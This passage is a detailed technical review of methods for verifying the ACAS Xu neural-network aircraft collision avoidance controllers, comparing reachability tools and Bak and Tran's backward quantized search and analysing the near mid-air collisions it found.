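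Manzanas Lopez and colleagues worked backwards from a collision to define the encounters. They fixed the range, the bearing, the intruder's speed and the time to collision, then solved for the ownship's speed and the relative heading that would produce the collision. The usual starting range of 43,736 ft is the turning radius of an aircraft flying at 1,145 ft/s in a weak turn. Except in the head-on case, both aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because air traffic rules separate opposing traffic by altitude.

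| Encounter | Range (ft) | Bearing | Ownship (ft/s) | Intruder (ft/s) | Time to collision if both fly straight (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left abeam | 43,736 | 90° | 954.6 | 1,050 | 100 |
| Intruder tail chase | 43,736 | 180° | 462.6 | 900 | 100 |
| Right gaining | 43,736 | −135° | 100 | 200 | none |
| Left gaining | 43,736 | 135° | 204.9 | 600 | 100 |
| Left closing | 43,736 | 45° | 362.3 | 300 | 437 |
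| Right abeam | 43,736 | −90° | 609.3 | 750 | 100 |
| Right isosceles | 87,472 | −67.5° | 1,145.9 | 1,145 | 100 |
| Right closing | 43,736 | −45° | 636.2 | 450 | 100 |
| Ownship tail chase | 43,736 | 0° | 497.4 | 60 | 100 |
| Head-on | 120,000 | 0° | 600 | 600 | 100 |

The times follow from the published positions, speeds and headings. With the published values, the aircraft in the right gaining encounter miss each other by about 4,500 ft. An ownship speed of 116 ft/s would put them on a collision course, as in the other encounters, so the published 100 ft/s is probably an error or a late change.

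Neither version of the study states how many seconds of each encounter the analysis covers. It must cover at least 100 seconds (50 advisories), and about 437 seconds for the left closing encounter, to provide any information about the collision that each encounter was built around.

The starting sets are rectangles in which the ownship's position varies by 5,000 ft to either side and by 200 ft forwards and back. Some are much more dangerous than others. In the two abeam encounters the intruder closes in from the side, so moving the ownship sideways only changes when the aircraft meet, and every starting point would lead to an NMAC if neither aircraft turned. In the head-on encounter and the tail chases, a sideways shift of more than 500 ft is enough to avoid an NMAC, so nine tenths of the rectangle would be safe without any advisories. A proof for those nine tenths is still useful, because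 the networks could turn a safe pass into a collision.

### Two tools and their results

In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe the NNV tool as a collection of reachability algorithms for several kinds of sets. It includes the star methods above. For the aircraft, it relies on CORA, a separate tool for nonlinear equations of motion. CORA takes differential equations, so Manzanas Lopez and colleagues took the time derivatives of the formulas that convert positions to range and bearing. This added range, bearing and relative heading as state variables with their own equations, bringing the total to nine state variables.

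The other tool, nnenum, first bounds the network's output with a quick over-approximation. If more than one advisory is possible, it switches to exact analysis and splits the set into pieces with one advisory each. It keeps the original six state variables and replaces the conversion to range and bearing with a linear approximation computed numerically for each piece.

In the 2021 version, only nnenum handled the large rectangles. For NNV, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues moved the aircraft ahead to a point where the networks would still advise COC for at least two more steps, and started there from a square of ±100 ft. In the intruder tail chase, uncertainty in both directions made NNV split its sets until it ran out of memory, so they varied only the sideways position. In the journal version, they start both tools from the large rectangles and report all ten encounters safe with each.

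| | NNV | nnenum |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters reported safe | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time per encounter | 140,819 s (39 hours) | 172 s |
| Splitting of the starting set | in advance | as needed, at each step |
| Motion between advisories | can bound it | states at each advisory |

The journal article concludes that nnenum is about four orders of magnitude faster, but the times differ by a factor of about 820, which is closer to three orders. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also express the running time in simulations. In the time nnenum takes for one encounter, one could run 0.13 simulations per square foot of the rectangle, or about half a million in total. That is little computation for a result that covers every point, if the result is sound.

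The networks mostly turn the ownship away from the side the intruder approaches from. In the right closing encounter, left turns begin after the ownship has flown about 25,000 ft. In the head-on encounter, weak right turns begin after about 30,000 ft, when the aircraft are about 60,000 ft apart and the intruder has just come within the networks' range of 60,760 ft.

In the ownship tail chase, the ownship is biased toward turning right. Even when it starts up to about 2,000 ft to the left of the intruder's track, it turns right and crosses that track, although it would often have passed the intruder safely by flying straight. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the aircraft always stay much farther apart than 500 ft, but they give no minimum distances.

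Manzanas Lopez and colleagues credit star sets with an improvement over Clavière and colleagues, who left about a quarter of the starting states unproved in the hardest directions. The comparison is unfair to the earlier work, which started the aircraft 8,000 ft apart with a one-second delay and covered every inward heading. In the newer study, the aircraft start at least 43,736 ft apart and the advisories take effect at once. Star sets are tighter than boxes, but neither study reports running both methods on the same encounters with these networks.

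### When the two tools disagree

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared the tools by running 1,000 random simulations of each encounter in both. The ownship's positions agreed to within a hundred-millionth of a foot in seven encounters and to within a foot in the left abeam encounter. They differed by up to 271 ft in the head-on encounter and by up to about 1,100 ft in the intruder tail chase. In each of these two encounters, the difference comes from a single step at which the tools issue different advisories, and in the tail chase this is the fifth step.

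Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspect that the two tools disagree because of their different solvers or small differences in the aircraft model. Both encounters are symmetrical, with the intruder exactly ahead or exactly behind, and in the tail chase the bearing jumps from −π to π in the middle of the starting set. A tiny rounding difference near such a boundary can change the advisory. Both tools found both encounters safe, so the disagreement does not undermine those results. But a proof about one implementation need not hold for another, including the aircraft's own software.

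### What limits the method

The conversion to range and bearing is the main source of error in nnenum. If the intruder is 43,736 ft dead ahead of the centre of the starting set, a linear approximation around that centre gives the same range for every sideways shift of the ownship. At a shift of 5,000 ft, the true range is 285 ft longer. The error falls with the square of the width, so it is under 3 ft for a piece that extends 500 ft to either side of its centre. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues rely on this effect, because exact analysis cuts the set into small pieces.

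Their evidence for its accuracy is that the computed sets look like the simulated trajectories. They don't describe a bound on the error, and an error of a few feet can change the advisory for states near a boundary. The nnenum results are therefore very good approximations but not sound, because a sound method would enlarge each set by the largest possible error. NNV's results come from over-approximations, so they are the stronger evidence for these ten encounters.

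Sets also multiply when several advisories are possible. In an example from Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, every set allows two advisories, and a program that pairs every set with every advisory found at that step has 781,250 sets by the tenth step. Their addition to NNV records which advisory belongs to which set, which reduces the number to 512. The number still doubles at every step, which would be impractical over 50 steps. In nnenum the growth slows because smaller pieces are less likely to straddle another boundary. NNV's published algorithm carries the whole set forward under each possible advisory, so its sets don't shrink in this way, which may explain part of the difference in running time.

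Hybrid zonotopes can also limit the growth. These sets resemble stars but include variables that can take only two values, so one set can hold both sides of every ReLU cut. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) applies them to a vertical collision avoidance benchmark with nine networks of 100 ReLUs each, and shows that five of the nine can be left out of the closed loop over a large part of the state space. CORA and two similar tools, JuliaReach and POLAR, could not analyse that closed loop with sets. The same result has not yet been shown for turning encounters, which would also require a conversion to range and bearing.

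The starting sets are the most serious limit. A rectangle of 10,000 by 400 ft is large compared with the collision circle, but the heading and both speeds are single values, so the ten sets together have zero volume in the five-dimensional space of encounters. As a rough estimate, nnenum would need about two weeks to cover the edge of the networks' range with such rectangles, for one pair of speeds and every inward heading in steps of one degree. This would still leave out the headings in between. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state that the ten encounters are not meant to cover the state space. Bak and Tran, both members of the group, later called the starting sets in such work small, and found collisions with the same networks by searching backwards.

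### Joining nnenum to Verse

In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues at the University of Illinois connected nnenum to Verse, a Python library for analysing scenarios with several moving agents. Their program keeps a queue of state sets, each paired with an advisory. It takes a pair from the queue, uses Verse to compute where the aircraft can be one second later, checks that region for safety, and uses nnenum to find which advisories are possible next. It then adds the new set to the queue with each possible advisory.

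They present the combination as filling a gap, since earlier verification often left out the aircraft's motion, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues and Clavière and colleagues had already included it. Verse mainly adds convenience, because it is a general library in which users can describe other agents and other rules of behaviour.

Verse also computes motion differently, by running simulations and learning from them how far apart nearby trajectories can drift. The resulting bound is only probably approximately correct, meaning that with high confidence it holds for most trajectories, but not necessarily all. This matters little in these scenarios because the ownship's starting heading and speed are exact, so trajectories that receive the same advisories run parallel and don't drift apart.

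Puthumanaillam and colleagues report two scenarios. In both, the ownship starts somewhere on a line 2,000 ft long, and the intruder flies straight.

| | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Time covered (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 148 | 579 | 96 | no computed region crosses the intruder's path |
| Scenario 2 | 690 | 1,147 | 100 | about half of the computed regions cross it |

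In scenario 1, straight flight would bring the aircraft within a few hundred feet of each other after about 76 seconds, and the networks turn the ownship right in time. Puthumanaillam and colleagues conclude that the advisories are safe, but they give no minimum distance, and an ownship that stays off the intruder's path could still come within 500 ft of the intruder.

The Scenario 2 results are less conclusive about both danger and safety. Two aircraft can cross the same point at different times, so the crossings don't establish an NMAC, and Puthumanaillam and colleagues call the encounters only potentially unsafe. They count the other starting points as safe, but the analysis stops at 100 seconds. Based on the published starting positions and speeds, if both aircraft flew straight, they would still be about 3,500 ft apart and closing at that time, and would be closest at about 107 seconds.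 A longer analysis would be needed to show that any of those starting points is safe.

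## Bak and Tran's method: searching backwards from the collision

The star-set studies followed ten encounters with exact headings and speeds. Bak and Tran aimed to cover every starting position, heading and speed in the operating range of the same networks. They rounded states to a grid and searched backwards from the NMAC states, which make up a tiny part of the encounter space.

All their assumptions favour the networks: perfect sensors, constant speeds, a straight-flying intruder, exact and immediate turns, and a collision check only once a second.

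### Jia and Rinard: running the network on every grid point

The rounding idea was a year old. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, had put a rounding step *q* in front of a network *f*:

$$f^q(x)=f(q(x))$$

Because *q*(*x*) takes only finitely many values, one can check an open-loop property by running the network on every grid point the property covers. The lookup table already rounds its inputs this way in flight. If the rounding grid contains all the table's grid points, the network with rounded inputs gives the same scores at those points as the original network.

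Jia and Rinard could not obtain the ACAS Xu training data, which its owners withheld for regulatory reasons, so they extended HorizontalCAS to five inputs and trained two networks. The small one has five hidden layers of 50 units, and the large one has seven of 100. Their grid has 860,672 points, covering 32 ranges, 41 bearings, 41 relative headings and four speeds for each aircraft. They tested the ninth property of the Reluplex paper, which requires a strong left turn when a nearby intruder is slightly to the right on a nearly opposite heading.

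| Method | Small network (s) | Large network (s) |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, several cores | 0.622 | 171.239 |
| The 60 grid points inside the property's region, one core | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| All 860,672 grid points, one core | 0.384 | 0.866 |

ReluVal took 275 times as long on the large network as on the small one, while the time for the full grid only doubled. Since one pass over the grid can check any number of properties, the third row is an upper limit on the time needed to check all of them together.

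The 60 points are probably too few. The property covers bearings from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, an interval that contains the grid bearings −0.157 and −0.314. Bearings between −0.4 and −0.393 round to −0.471, so the rounded network also uses that grid bearing, and the paper's definition would include it. With three bearings, two ownship speeds and three intruder speeds, the count would be a multiple of 18, which 60 is not. The correct number seems to be 90. The error affects less than half a degree of bearing, and checking the full grid would avoid it.

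Enumeration also avoids errors from ignoring floating-point rounding, if it runs the same implementation of the network as the aircraft or an accurate simulation of it. Most verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact numbers, and Jia and Rinard note that Reluplex occasionally produced false counterexamples for this reason.

### Rounding the state instead of the inputs

Jia and Rinard round the range, bearing and relative heading that the network receives. In Cartesian coordinates, a cell of ranges and bearings is a piece of a ring, and a star set cannot be cut exactly along its curved edges. For the closed loop, Bak and Tran therefore round the difference in position, (*x*int − *x*own, *y*int − *y*own), to squares of side *q*pos, the ownship's heading to steps of *q*θ, and the two speeds to steps of *q*vel. The borders between squares and between headings are then flat in the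 state variables, and the speeds never change during an encounter, so cutting a star set along the grid only adds linear constraints.

The rounding changes only the network's inputs. The aircraft still move according to their true positions and speeds. Bak and Tran call the networks with this rounding the quantized system and the public networks without it the original system.

The grid is aligned with the intruder's track because the analysis fixes the intruder's heading as due east. An aircraft could compute the same rounded position from its ordinary inputs by rounding ρ cos(θ − ψ) and ρ sin(θ − ψ). If it rounded along its own heading or true north, the controller would be different and the proof would not apply.

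This grid does not contain the table's grid points, so Jia and Rinard's accuracy argument does not apply. Because the squares are all the same size, they also cause larger bearing errors when the aircraft are close. With *q*pos = 500 ft, the network's input position can be wrong by up to 354 ft, which shifts the bearing by about a third of a degree at 60,000 ft but by up to 20° at 1,000 ft.

### Covering the unsafe states

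Only relative position and heading matter, so Bak and Tran place the intruder at the origin, flying due east, at the moment of the NMAC. They then cover every possible ownship state at that moment with small sets they call partitions. Their first run used grid sizes of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5°.

| Quantity at the moment of the NMAC | Values to cover | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Ownship's position | a square of 1,000 by 1,000 ft around the collision circle | 4 |
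| Ownship's speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 11 |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 12 |
| Ownship's heading | a full turn | 240 |
| Advisory during the last second | COC, WL, WR, SL, SR | 5 |
| Tau | fixed at zero, or counting down | 2 |

There are 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 partitions. Each consists of an eight-dimensional star set (two position and two velocity dimensions per aircraft), an advisory, and a rule for tau.

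A forward analysis would start from the circle of radius 60,760 ft, which crosses at least 760 squares of the same size, all with COC as the previous advisory. The backward search starts from only four squares with five possible advisories, or 20 combinations. The whole operating range contains about 46,000 squares, or roughly 1.5 billion grid states for each network once headings and speeds are included. The backward search needs to visit only the states from which a collision might follow.

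The partitions are slightly too large in two ways. The corners of the four squares are 707 ft from the intruder, outside the collision circle. Bak and Tran also enclose the possible velocities for each piece, which form a curved region between two circles, in a polygon with five corners. At 1,200 ft/s, the polygon includes speeds only about 0.1 ft/s too high. The extra states cannot make an unsafe system look safe, but a path that ends in a corner of a square would be a false alarm.

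Bak and Tran say they could extend the method to continuous time by enlarging the unsafe set before the search begins. For the fastest pair of aircraft, the separation needed at each check is 1,300 ft, as the analysis of Clavière and colleagues' objection showed. A circle of that radius needs 32 squares instead of four, so the number of partitions would grow at most eightfold. But more partitions would lead back to a starting state, so safety would be harder to prove.

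### One step of the search

A recursive procedure, check_state, receives a set of states *S*, the advisory *a* that the ownship followed during the second before *S*, and the value of tau. It works as follows:

1. Move *S* back by one second under advisory *a*. The result *P* contains exactly the states that lead into *S*.
2. Add one second to tau if tau is counting down, or leave it at zero.
3. Take each of the five advisories *b* that might have been in force before *a*, and carry out steps 4 to 7 for each.
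4. List the grid states that *P* touches. Linear programming gives the smallest box around *P*, and a second check discards the grid states in the box that do not meet *P*.
5. Run the network for previous advisory *b* and the new tau on each listed grid state, and keep those for which it returns *a*.
6. If a kept grid state lies wholly beyond 60,760 ft, stop and return "unsafe", because the path has reached a starting state.
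7. If the network returned *a* for every listed grid state, call the procedure on the whole of *P* with advisory *b*. Otherwise cut *P* along the grid and call the procedure on each kept piece.
8. If no call has returned "unsafe", return "safe".

Step 1 multiplies the set by the matrix exponential *e*^(−*A*), where *A* is the matrix of the linear equations of motion for advisory *a*. For the ownship, with a turn of *u* radians in the second and primes for the later state, this gives

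$$\begin{aligned}x&=x'-\tfrac{\sin u}{u}\,v_x'-\tfrac{1-\cos u}{u}\,v_y', & v_x&=\cos u\;v_x'+\sin u\;v_y'\\ y&=y'+\tfrac{1-\cos u}{u}\,v_x'-\tfrac{\sin u}{u}\,v_y', & v_y&=-\sin u\;v_x'+\cos u\;v_y'\end{aligned}$$

Suppose that at the moment of the NMAC the ownship is 250 ft east and 250 ft north of the intruder, and is flying north at 700 ft/s after one second of strong left. The intruder is flying east at 600 ft/s. One second earlier, the ownship was at (231.7, −449.7) with a heading of 87°, and the intruder was at (−600, 0). The range was 945 ft, the bearing 64.6° to the left and the relative heading −87°.

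The partition around this state contains ownship speeds from 700 to 800 ft/s, intruder speeds from 600 to 700 ft/s and headings from 90° to 91.5°. One second earlier, the intruder was between 579 and 1,200 ft west of the ownship and between 200 and 800 ft north of it. This region touches four grid squares, and every state in it has a heading between 87° and 88.5°. If the rounding uses the middle of each cell, the networks receive these inputs, all with a relative heading of −87.75°:

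| Centre of the square (intruder relative to ownship) | Range (ft) | Bearing |
|---|---|---|
| 750 ft west, 250 ft north | 791 | 73.8° |
| 750 ft west, 750 ft north | 1,061 | 47.3° |
| 1,250 ft west, 250 ft north | 1,275 | 80.9° |
| 1,250 ft west, 750 ft north | 1,458 | 61.3° |

The procedure runs five networks on four inputs, 20 evaluations in all. The state from the example lies in the first square, so the network receives a range of 791 ft instead of 945 ft. If only *N*(3,1) returns strong left, and only for the last two squares, the search continues with those two pieces of *P* and weak right as the previous advisory. If no network returns strong left for any square, no path in the quantized system leads to this partition, and the procedure returns "safe" after one step.

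Some branches should end this early, especially those in which the last advisory was COC, because a network would have had to advise COC about a second before the collision, which the table's penalties for an NMAC discourage. Branches that continue take more computation as they get longer. When a minute of straight flight is traced backwards, a speed range of 100 ft/s becomes a position range of 6,000 ft, and the set from this example would touch more than 200 squares unless earlier steps had cut it.

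The heading range, in contrast, never widens. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5° in a second and a strong turn by 3°, so with *q*θ = 1.5° every turn moves each heading cell exactly onto another.

The backward search also avoids the over-approximations of Julian and Kochenderfer's cell method. It moves each piece of a set only under an advisory that the network gives for that piece, and it keeps only the part of a grid cell that lies in *P*. Apart from the small excess in the initial partitions, the computed sets contain only states from which the quantized system reaches the partition. Two aircraft on parallel courses at equal speeds therefore no longer drift towards each other in the analysis, as they did in the cell method.

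### Why a "safe" result covers the quantized system

By the soundness theorem, if the procedure returns "safe" for every partition, the quantized system has no path from a starting state to an NMAC. Bak and Tran prove this by contradiction. Suppose such a path exists, with states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. The last state *s*ₙ lies in one of the partitions, because they cover all unsafe states and all five last advisories. Because step 1 is exact, *P* contains the previous state *s*ₙ₋₁, so its grid state is on the list in step 4. The ownship received that partition's last advisory, so the correct network returns this advisory for the grid state, and step 5 keeps the grid state. The next call therefore receives a set that contains *s*ₙ₋₁. Repeating the argument leads back to *s*₁, where step 6 would have returned "unsafe".

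The argument does not limit the length of the path, so such a proof has no time horizon. The backward search ends only when no predecessors remain, whereas Clavière and colleagues had to stop after 20 seconds.

The end of the proof has a small gap. A starting state is any state beyond 60,760 ft, but step 6 accepts a grid state only if all of it lies beyond that distance. The test can miss a path that starts at 60,800 ft in a square that straddles the limit. Defining a starting state as one in a square wholly beyond the limit would close the gap. The change would matter little in practice, because real encounters begin farther away.

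The theorem also does not guarantee that the search ends. If a network advised COC to two aircraft flying side by side 400 ft apart at equal speed, their relative position would be the same at every earlier second, and the search would continue forever. Bak and Tran mention in a footnote that endless paths could exist in theory but that they did not observe any. The theorem does not cover such a pair, although it is an NMAC, because the path never starts out of range. Nor does it cover any encounter in which the system is switched on with the intruder already close.

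Bak and Tran list freedom from floating-point errors among the advantages of running networks instead of verifying them. This holds for the networks, but the matrix exponentials and linear programs also use floating-point numbers, and a rounding error there could make the search miss a grid state that *P* barely touches. Rounding positions to the grid also means that a tiny difference in position near the edge of any square can change the advisory. Teuber and colleagues (2025) show in general that control strategies proved safe in exact arithmetic can fail under arbitrarily small errors, and Bak and Tran's theorem assumes that there are none.

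### Refining the grid until something is proved

If the procedure returns "unsafe", the path it found may exist only because of the rounding. To check, Bak and Tran choose a witness from the path's set of starting states. They use the Chebyshev centre, the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set, because it is far from the edges, where numerical problems occur. They then simulate the encounter from the witness with the original networks. If the simulation ends in an NMAC, they have a real counterexample. Otherwise, they halve one of the three grid sizes, taking them in turn, and search again.

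Halving the grid spacing for position, speed and heading multiplies the number of partitions by 32, to about 40 million. Position accounts for a factor of four, the two speeds for another four and heading for two.

The completeness theorem states that this process always ends, with either a proof that the quantized system is safe or a counterexample in the original system. The main part of the proof covers "robustly unsafe" systems, in which all the states in some ball of starting states receive the same sequence of advisories and end in an NMAC. Each advisory corresponds to an invertible matrix, so the product of these matrices is also invertible and maps the ball to an ellipsoid of unsafe states with nonzero volume. Once the grid is fine enough, a whole partition fits inside the ellipsoid. Bak and Tran conclude that every witness from that partition lies in the original ball and leads to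 a real collision.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. An unsafe state can have several histories, because more than one of the five networks may give the required advisory at the same predecessor. The procedure returns the first history it finds, which may be one that the original networks would not produce, for instance because it passes through a grid square on the boundary between two advisories. Finer grids still have such squares. To repair the argument, the search would have to replay every unsafe history of a partition, not just the first. The proof also needs the grid to be fine enough that rounding changes none of the advisories on the real path, which is plausible for a robust collision.

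For a system that is unsafe but not robustly so, the theorem relies on finite precision. The networks use 32-bit numbers, so if the grid sizes keep halving, the difference between the rounded and the original state eventually becomes too small for those numbers to represent. Near 60,000 ft, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.004 ft apart, and reducing a 500 ft grid to that spacing takes 17 halvings. The speeds need about 20 halvings each and the heading 17. Together, these halvings would multiply the number of partitions by roughly 10²⁷.

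Bak and Tran call this part of the proof less practical and suggest refining only the regions where the coarser grid gave a collision. This is a sensible way to find counterexamples, but it cannot prove safety because the grid is part of the controller. If some partitions pass with 500 ft squares and others only with 250 ft squares, no single controller has been shown to be safe.

The theorem has a larger limit. The process stops at the first grid for which the quantized system is safe, and Bak and Tran state that the original system may still be unsafe. Within one square, the original network may advise weak left on one side and COC on the other. If it advises weak left at the centre, the analysis applies weak left to the whole square and never examines the flights that follow COC.

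The proof applies only to an aircraft that flies with the rounding step. Bak and Tran think this could be attractive for certification, because a network behind a rounding step behaves like a large lookup table and the method works for any size or type of network. They expect the rounding to degrade performance only slightly, but they give no alert rates or simulated collision rates for the rounded networks. Someone would need to measure those rates to judge whether the rounded networks are a good replacement.

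### Later uses and criticism

Sheikhi and Bak accept that rounding scales better than other methods but warn that it may not suit controllers with more inputs. After the symmetry argument, the encounter has five quantities to round, which gives 1.5 billion grid states. A sixth quantity with 100 values would give 150 billion. The backward search visits only part of the grid, but the number of partitions grows in the same way.

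Since 2023, the US National Science Foundation has funded a five-year project on rounding at Stony Brook University, with about $549,000. According to the project description, Stony Brook University's *CAREER*, a finer grid keeps the rounded network closer to the original but makes it harder to verify. The project proposes repairing components as well as verifying them. Its poster, by Bak (2024), in *CAREER*, limits the goal to networks "with small numbers of inputs".

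The poster also addresses a weakness of step 7, which can make more calls than necessary. In an illustration in the 2022 paper, *P* touches nine grid states and the network returns the required advisory for eight of them, so the procedure makes eight calls, although three convex pieces would cover the same states. Bak plans to use linear constraint decision diagrams, which store a set as a branching series of tests on linear inequalities, so one diagram can hold a non-convex set. These diagrams are hard to keep small. For example, the union of the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 3 to 5 needs only two constraints, but the reduction shown on the poster leaves three.

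The one-second cycle is another limit, and other systems have similar limits. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) study a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Earlier analyses of that system could verify less of the state space as the controller ran faster, because over-approximation errors built up at every step. The three researchers let the controller act continuously and replace it in each cell of the state space with a linear model plus an error bound. They then build a graph of which cells lead to which and search it backwards from the unsafe cells.

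That search uses whole cells, so it over-approximates, whereas Bak and Tran's sets would stay exact at a higher advisory rate, though they would need more computation. At ten advisories a second, a weak turn changes the heading by 0.15° per step, so keeping the heading cells aligned would take ten times as many partitions, each with ten times as many steps to follow.

Backward search is still less common than forward analysis. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to known techniques scaling poorly. Their method handles nonlinear motion without rounding the controller's inputs. It computes an over-approximation of the states that lead to the target and an under-approximation, which contains only states that lead there, and combines both with forward analysis. An under-approximation of the states that lead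 to an NMAC would prove danger directly, whereas Bak and Tran must replay a collision in the original networks to confirm it.

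## The collisions Bak and Tran found, and the speeds at which they found none

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu is Unsafe*, first tried to prove safety for the whole operating range. They ran the backward search on a cloud machine with 128 virtual CPUs, starting from the 1,267,200 partitions of the coarse grid. Within a minute, the search reached a starting state. They replayed the encounter from that state on the original networks, without rounding, and it ended in an NMAC. Searching the partitions in a different order produced a different counterexample, usually also in less than a minute.

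The attempt at a proof ended there, so the paper has no count or map of the unsafe partitions. It gives full traces of four NMACs, two from this first search and two from later searches that restricted one aircraft's speed.

### Four starting states

| | Slow ownship | Tail chase | Fast ownship | Slow intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range at the start (ft) | 62,001 | 61,462 | 61,019 | 60,960 |
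| Bearing of the intruder | 63.3° left | 165.0° left | 45.9° left | 42.8° right |
| Relative heading | −110.7° | −17.0° | −91.4° | 126.0° |
| Ownship speed (ft/s) | 140.4 | 114.3 | 964.1 | 110.8 |
| Intruder speed (ft/s) | 1,113.2 | 1,100.3 | 1,198.4 | 390.1 |
| Tau at the start (s) | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Advisories | COC 2 s, WR 36 s, WR and SR mixed 10 s, SR 10 s | COC 7 s, WR 47 s, SR 4 s, WR 2 s, SR 1 s | COC 5 s, WR 63 s, SR 7 s | COC 55 s, WL 86 s, SR 16 s |
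| Separation at the last step (ft) | 309.3 | 253.5 | 498.5 | 470.9 |
| Separation if both had flown straight (ft) | 493 | 4,257 | 56,100 | 75 |

The last row is not in the paper. It follows from the published starting states by a short calculation. With the ownship at the origin and its heading along the x-axis, the intruder's velocity relative to the ownship is **w**, and the closest distance in straight flight is *d*:

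$$\mathbf{w}=(v_{int}\cos\psi-v_{own},\ v_{int}\sin\psi),\qquad d=\frac{\rho\,\lvert w_y\cos\theta-w_x\sin\theta\rvert}{\lvert\mathbf{w}\rvert}$$

For the slow ownship, **w** is (−533.2, −1,041.6), which gives a closing speed of 1,170.1 ft/s. The expression between the bars is 9.30 ft/s, so *d* = 62,001 × 9.30 / 1,170.1, or about 493 ft, after 53 seconds. For the fast ownship, the row shows the distance when tau reaches zero, because the aircraft are vertically separated until then.

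In the slow-ownship and slow-intruder encounters, the advisories therefore failed to prevent an NMAC that would also have happened in straight flight. In the tail chase and the fast-ownship encounter, the advisories caused an NMAC that straight flight would have avoided.

Calculating both aircraft's motion through the last second by hand, without the networks, reproduces all four final separations to within a foot. The traces stop at the first check that counts as an NMAC, but in three of the encounters the aircraft get closer than the printed separation. The slow ownship and its intruder pass about 200 ft apart between the last two checks. In the tail chase, the aircraft pass about 110 ft apart just after the last check. In the encounter with the slow intruder, they come within about 460 ft.

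### Turning onto the intruder's course

In the slow-ownship encounter, the intruder crosses from left to right. The networks advise weak right at the first check with the intruder in range, 56 seconds before the NMAC. Bak and Tran attribute the NMAC to the ownship's low speed. They suggest either extending the operating range, which would probably require retraining, or adding a "do not turn" advisory, since COC in practice leaves the pilot free to manoeuvre.

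Neither suggestion seems to address the main problem. An ownship that obeyed "do not turn" would fly straight and pass 493 ft from the intruder, which is still an NMAC by 7 ft. Nor was the ownship short of time. Suppose it had held one advisory from the moment of the first turn:

| Advisory held from the first turn | Closest distance (ft) |
|---|---|
| Strong left | about 6,500 |
| Strong right | about 4,000 |
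| Weak left | about 2,750 |
| None (straight flight) | 493 |
| Weak right | about 450 |

The networks issued a weak right advisory, the worst of the five advisories, and strengthened the turn only when it was too late to help. Even at 140 ft/s, the ownship covers nearly 8,000 ft in 56 seconds, far more than it needs to get out of the way.

A weak right turn does badly because it brings the ownship round to the intruder's heading. One second before the last step, the two headings differ by less than 12°, and the ownship is about 765 ft ahead of an aircraft eight times as fast. All four encounters begin with the networks turning the ownship away from the side where the intruder is, as Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also observed in their ten encounters. In each of these four, the intruder is flying in that same direction. Matching the intruder's heading reduces the closing speed, but it can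 also keep the ownship in the intruder's path for longer.

Bak and Tran single out the tail chase as particularly concerning. The intruder starts far behind the ownship and to its left. If both aircraft flew straight, the intruder would cross about 13,000 ft behind the ownship and then overtake it on the right, coming no closer than 4,257 ft. Eight steps into the trace, with the aircraft 54,540 ft apart, the networks advise weak right. The ownship turns through 88.5° in all and flies into the intruder's path.

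Some alert may be reasonable here, because the decision process behind the lookup table assumes that an intruder may turn, and an intruder this fast could close a 4,000 ft gap with a small change of heading. The direction of the turn is hard to defend, since a left turn would have widened the gap. Bak and Tran use this encounter to criticise the usual safety measure for collision avoidance systems, which compares the number of NMACs in a large set of simulations with and without the system. A system can do well by this measure and still cause NMACs that would not have happened without it.

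### The fast ownship and a margin of 1.5 ft

In the fast-ownship encounter, the aircraft start at different altitudes, and tau, the time until they lose vertical separation, counts down from 75 seconds. If both flew straight, they would pass 4,736 ft apart after 39 seconds, with 36 seconds of vertical separation left, and would be about ten miles apart when tau reached zero.

The networks output COC until tau is 71. One second later the bearing has changed by only 0.15°, but tau has reached the value at which the system switches to the next network, which outputs weak right. The ownship turns through 115.5° and ends up nearly parallel to the intruder, which closes slowly from behind. The turn delays the pass by about 36 seconds, so it coincides with the loss of vertical separation.

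The result is barely an NMAC. One second before the end, the aircraft are 477 ft apart horizontally, but this does not count because tau is still 1. At tau = 0 they are 498.5 ft apart and separating at about 250 ft/s, so they leave the collision circle about 0.006 seconds later.

Bak and Tran judge from the plot that the ownship could have avoided the NMAC by ending its right turn a few seconds earlier. The arithmetic supports this, since if the ownship had flown straight for the last seven seconds, the aircraft would have been about 830 ft apart at tau = 0 and never closer than about 640 ft afterwards.

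This is also the one trace affected by the disagreement over whether the sixth tau value is 40 or 50. The choice matters for ten seconds in the middle of the long weak right turn, and in both places the network that would run with 40 was already advising weak right a second earlier. A rerun would probably give the same advisories, but a single different one could move the aircraft by more than 1.5 ft, so this is the least certain of the four results.

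### The jump in bearing

The slow-intruder encounter is the longest of the four and has the most ordinary speeds, 66 knots for the ownship and 231 knots for the intruder. Bak and Tran describe it as a 159-second trace, although their table has 158 steps. The aircraft start on a course to pass 75 ft apart. The networks output COC until the intruder is about 35,400 ft away, then weak left for 86 seconds. At step 142, with the intruder 4,852 ft directly behind, the output changes to strong right and stays there until the NMAC.

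In the second before the switch, the intruder's real direction changed by only 1.3°, but its bearing jumped from −179.29° to 179.39°. A network trained on bearings between −180° and 180° is not constrained to give similar scores at the two ends of that range. Bak and Tran suspect that the jump is the root cause.

Another possible explanation is that the network is copying the lookup table, which might itself switch turn direction near the line directly behind the ownship. A sensible policy might switch there, because turning right moves away from an intruder behind and to the left, and turning left moves away from one behind and to the right.

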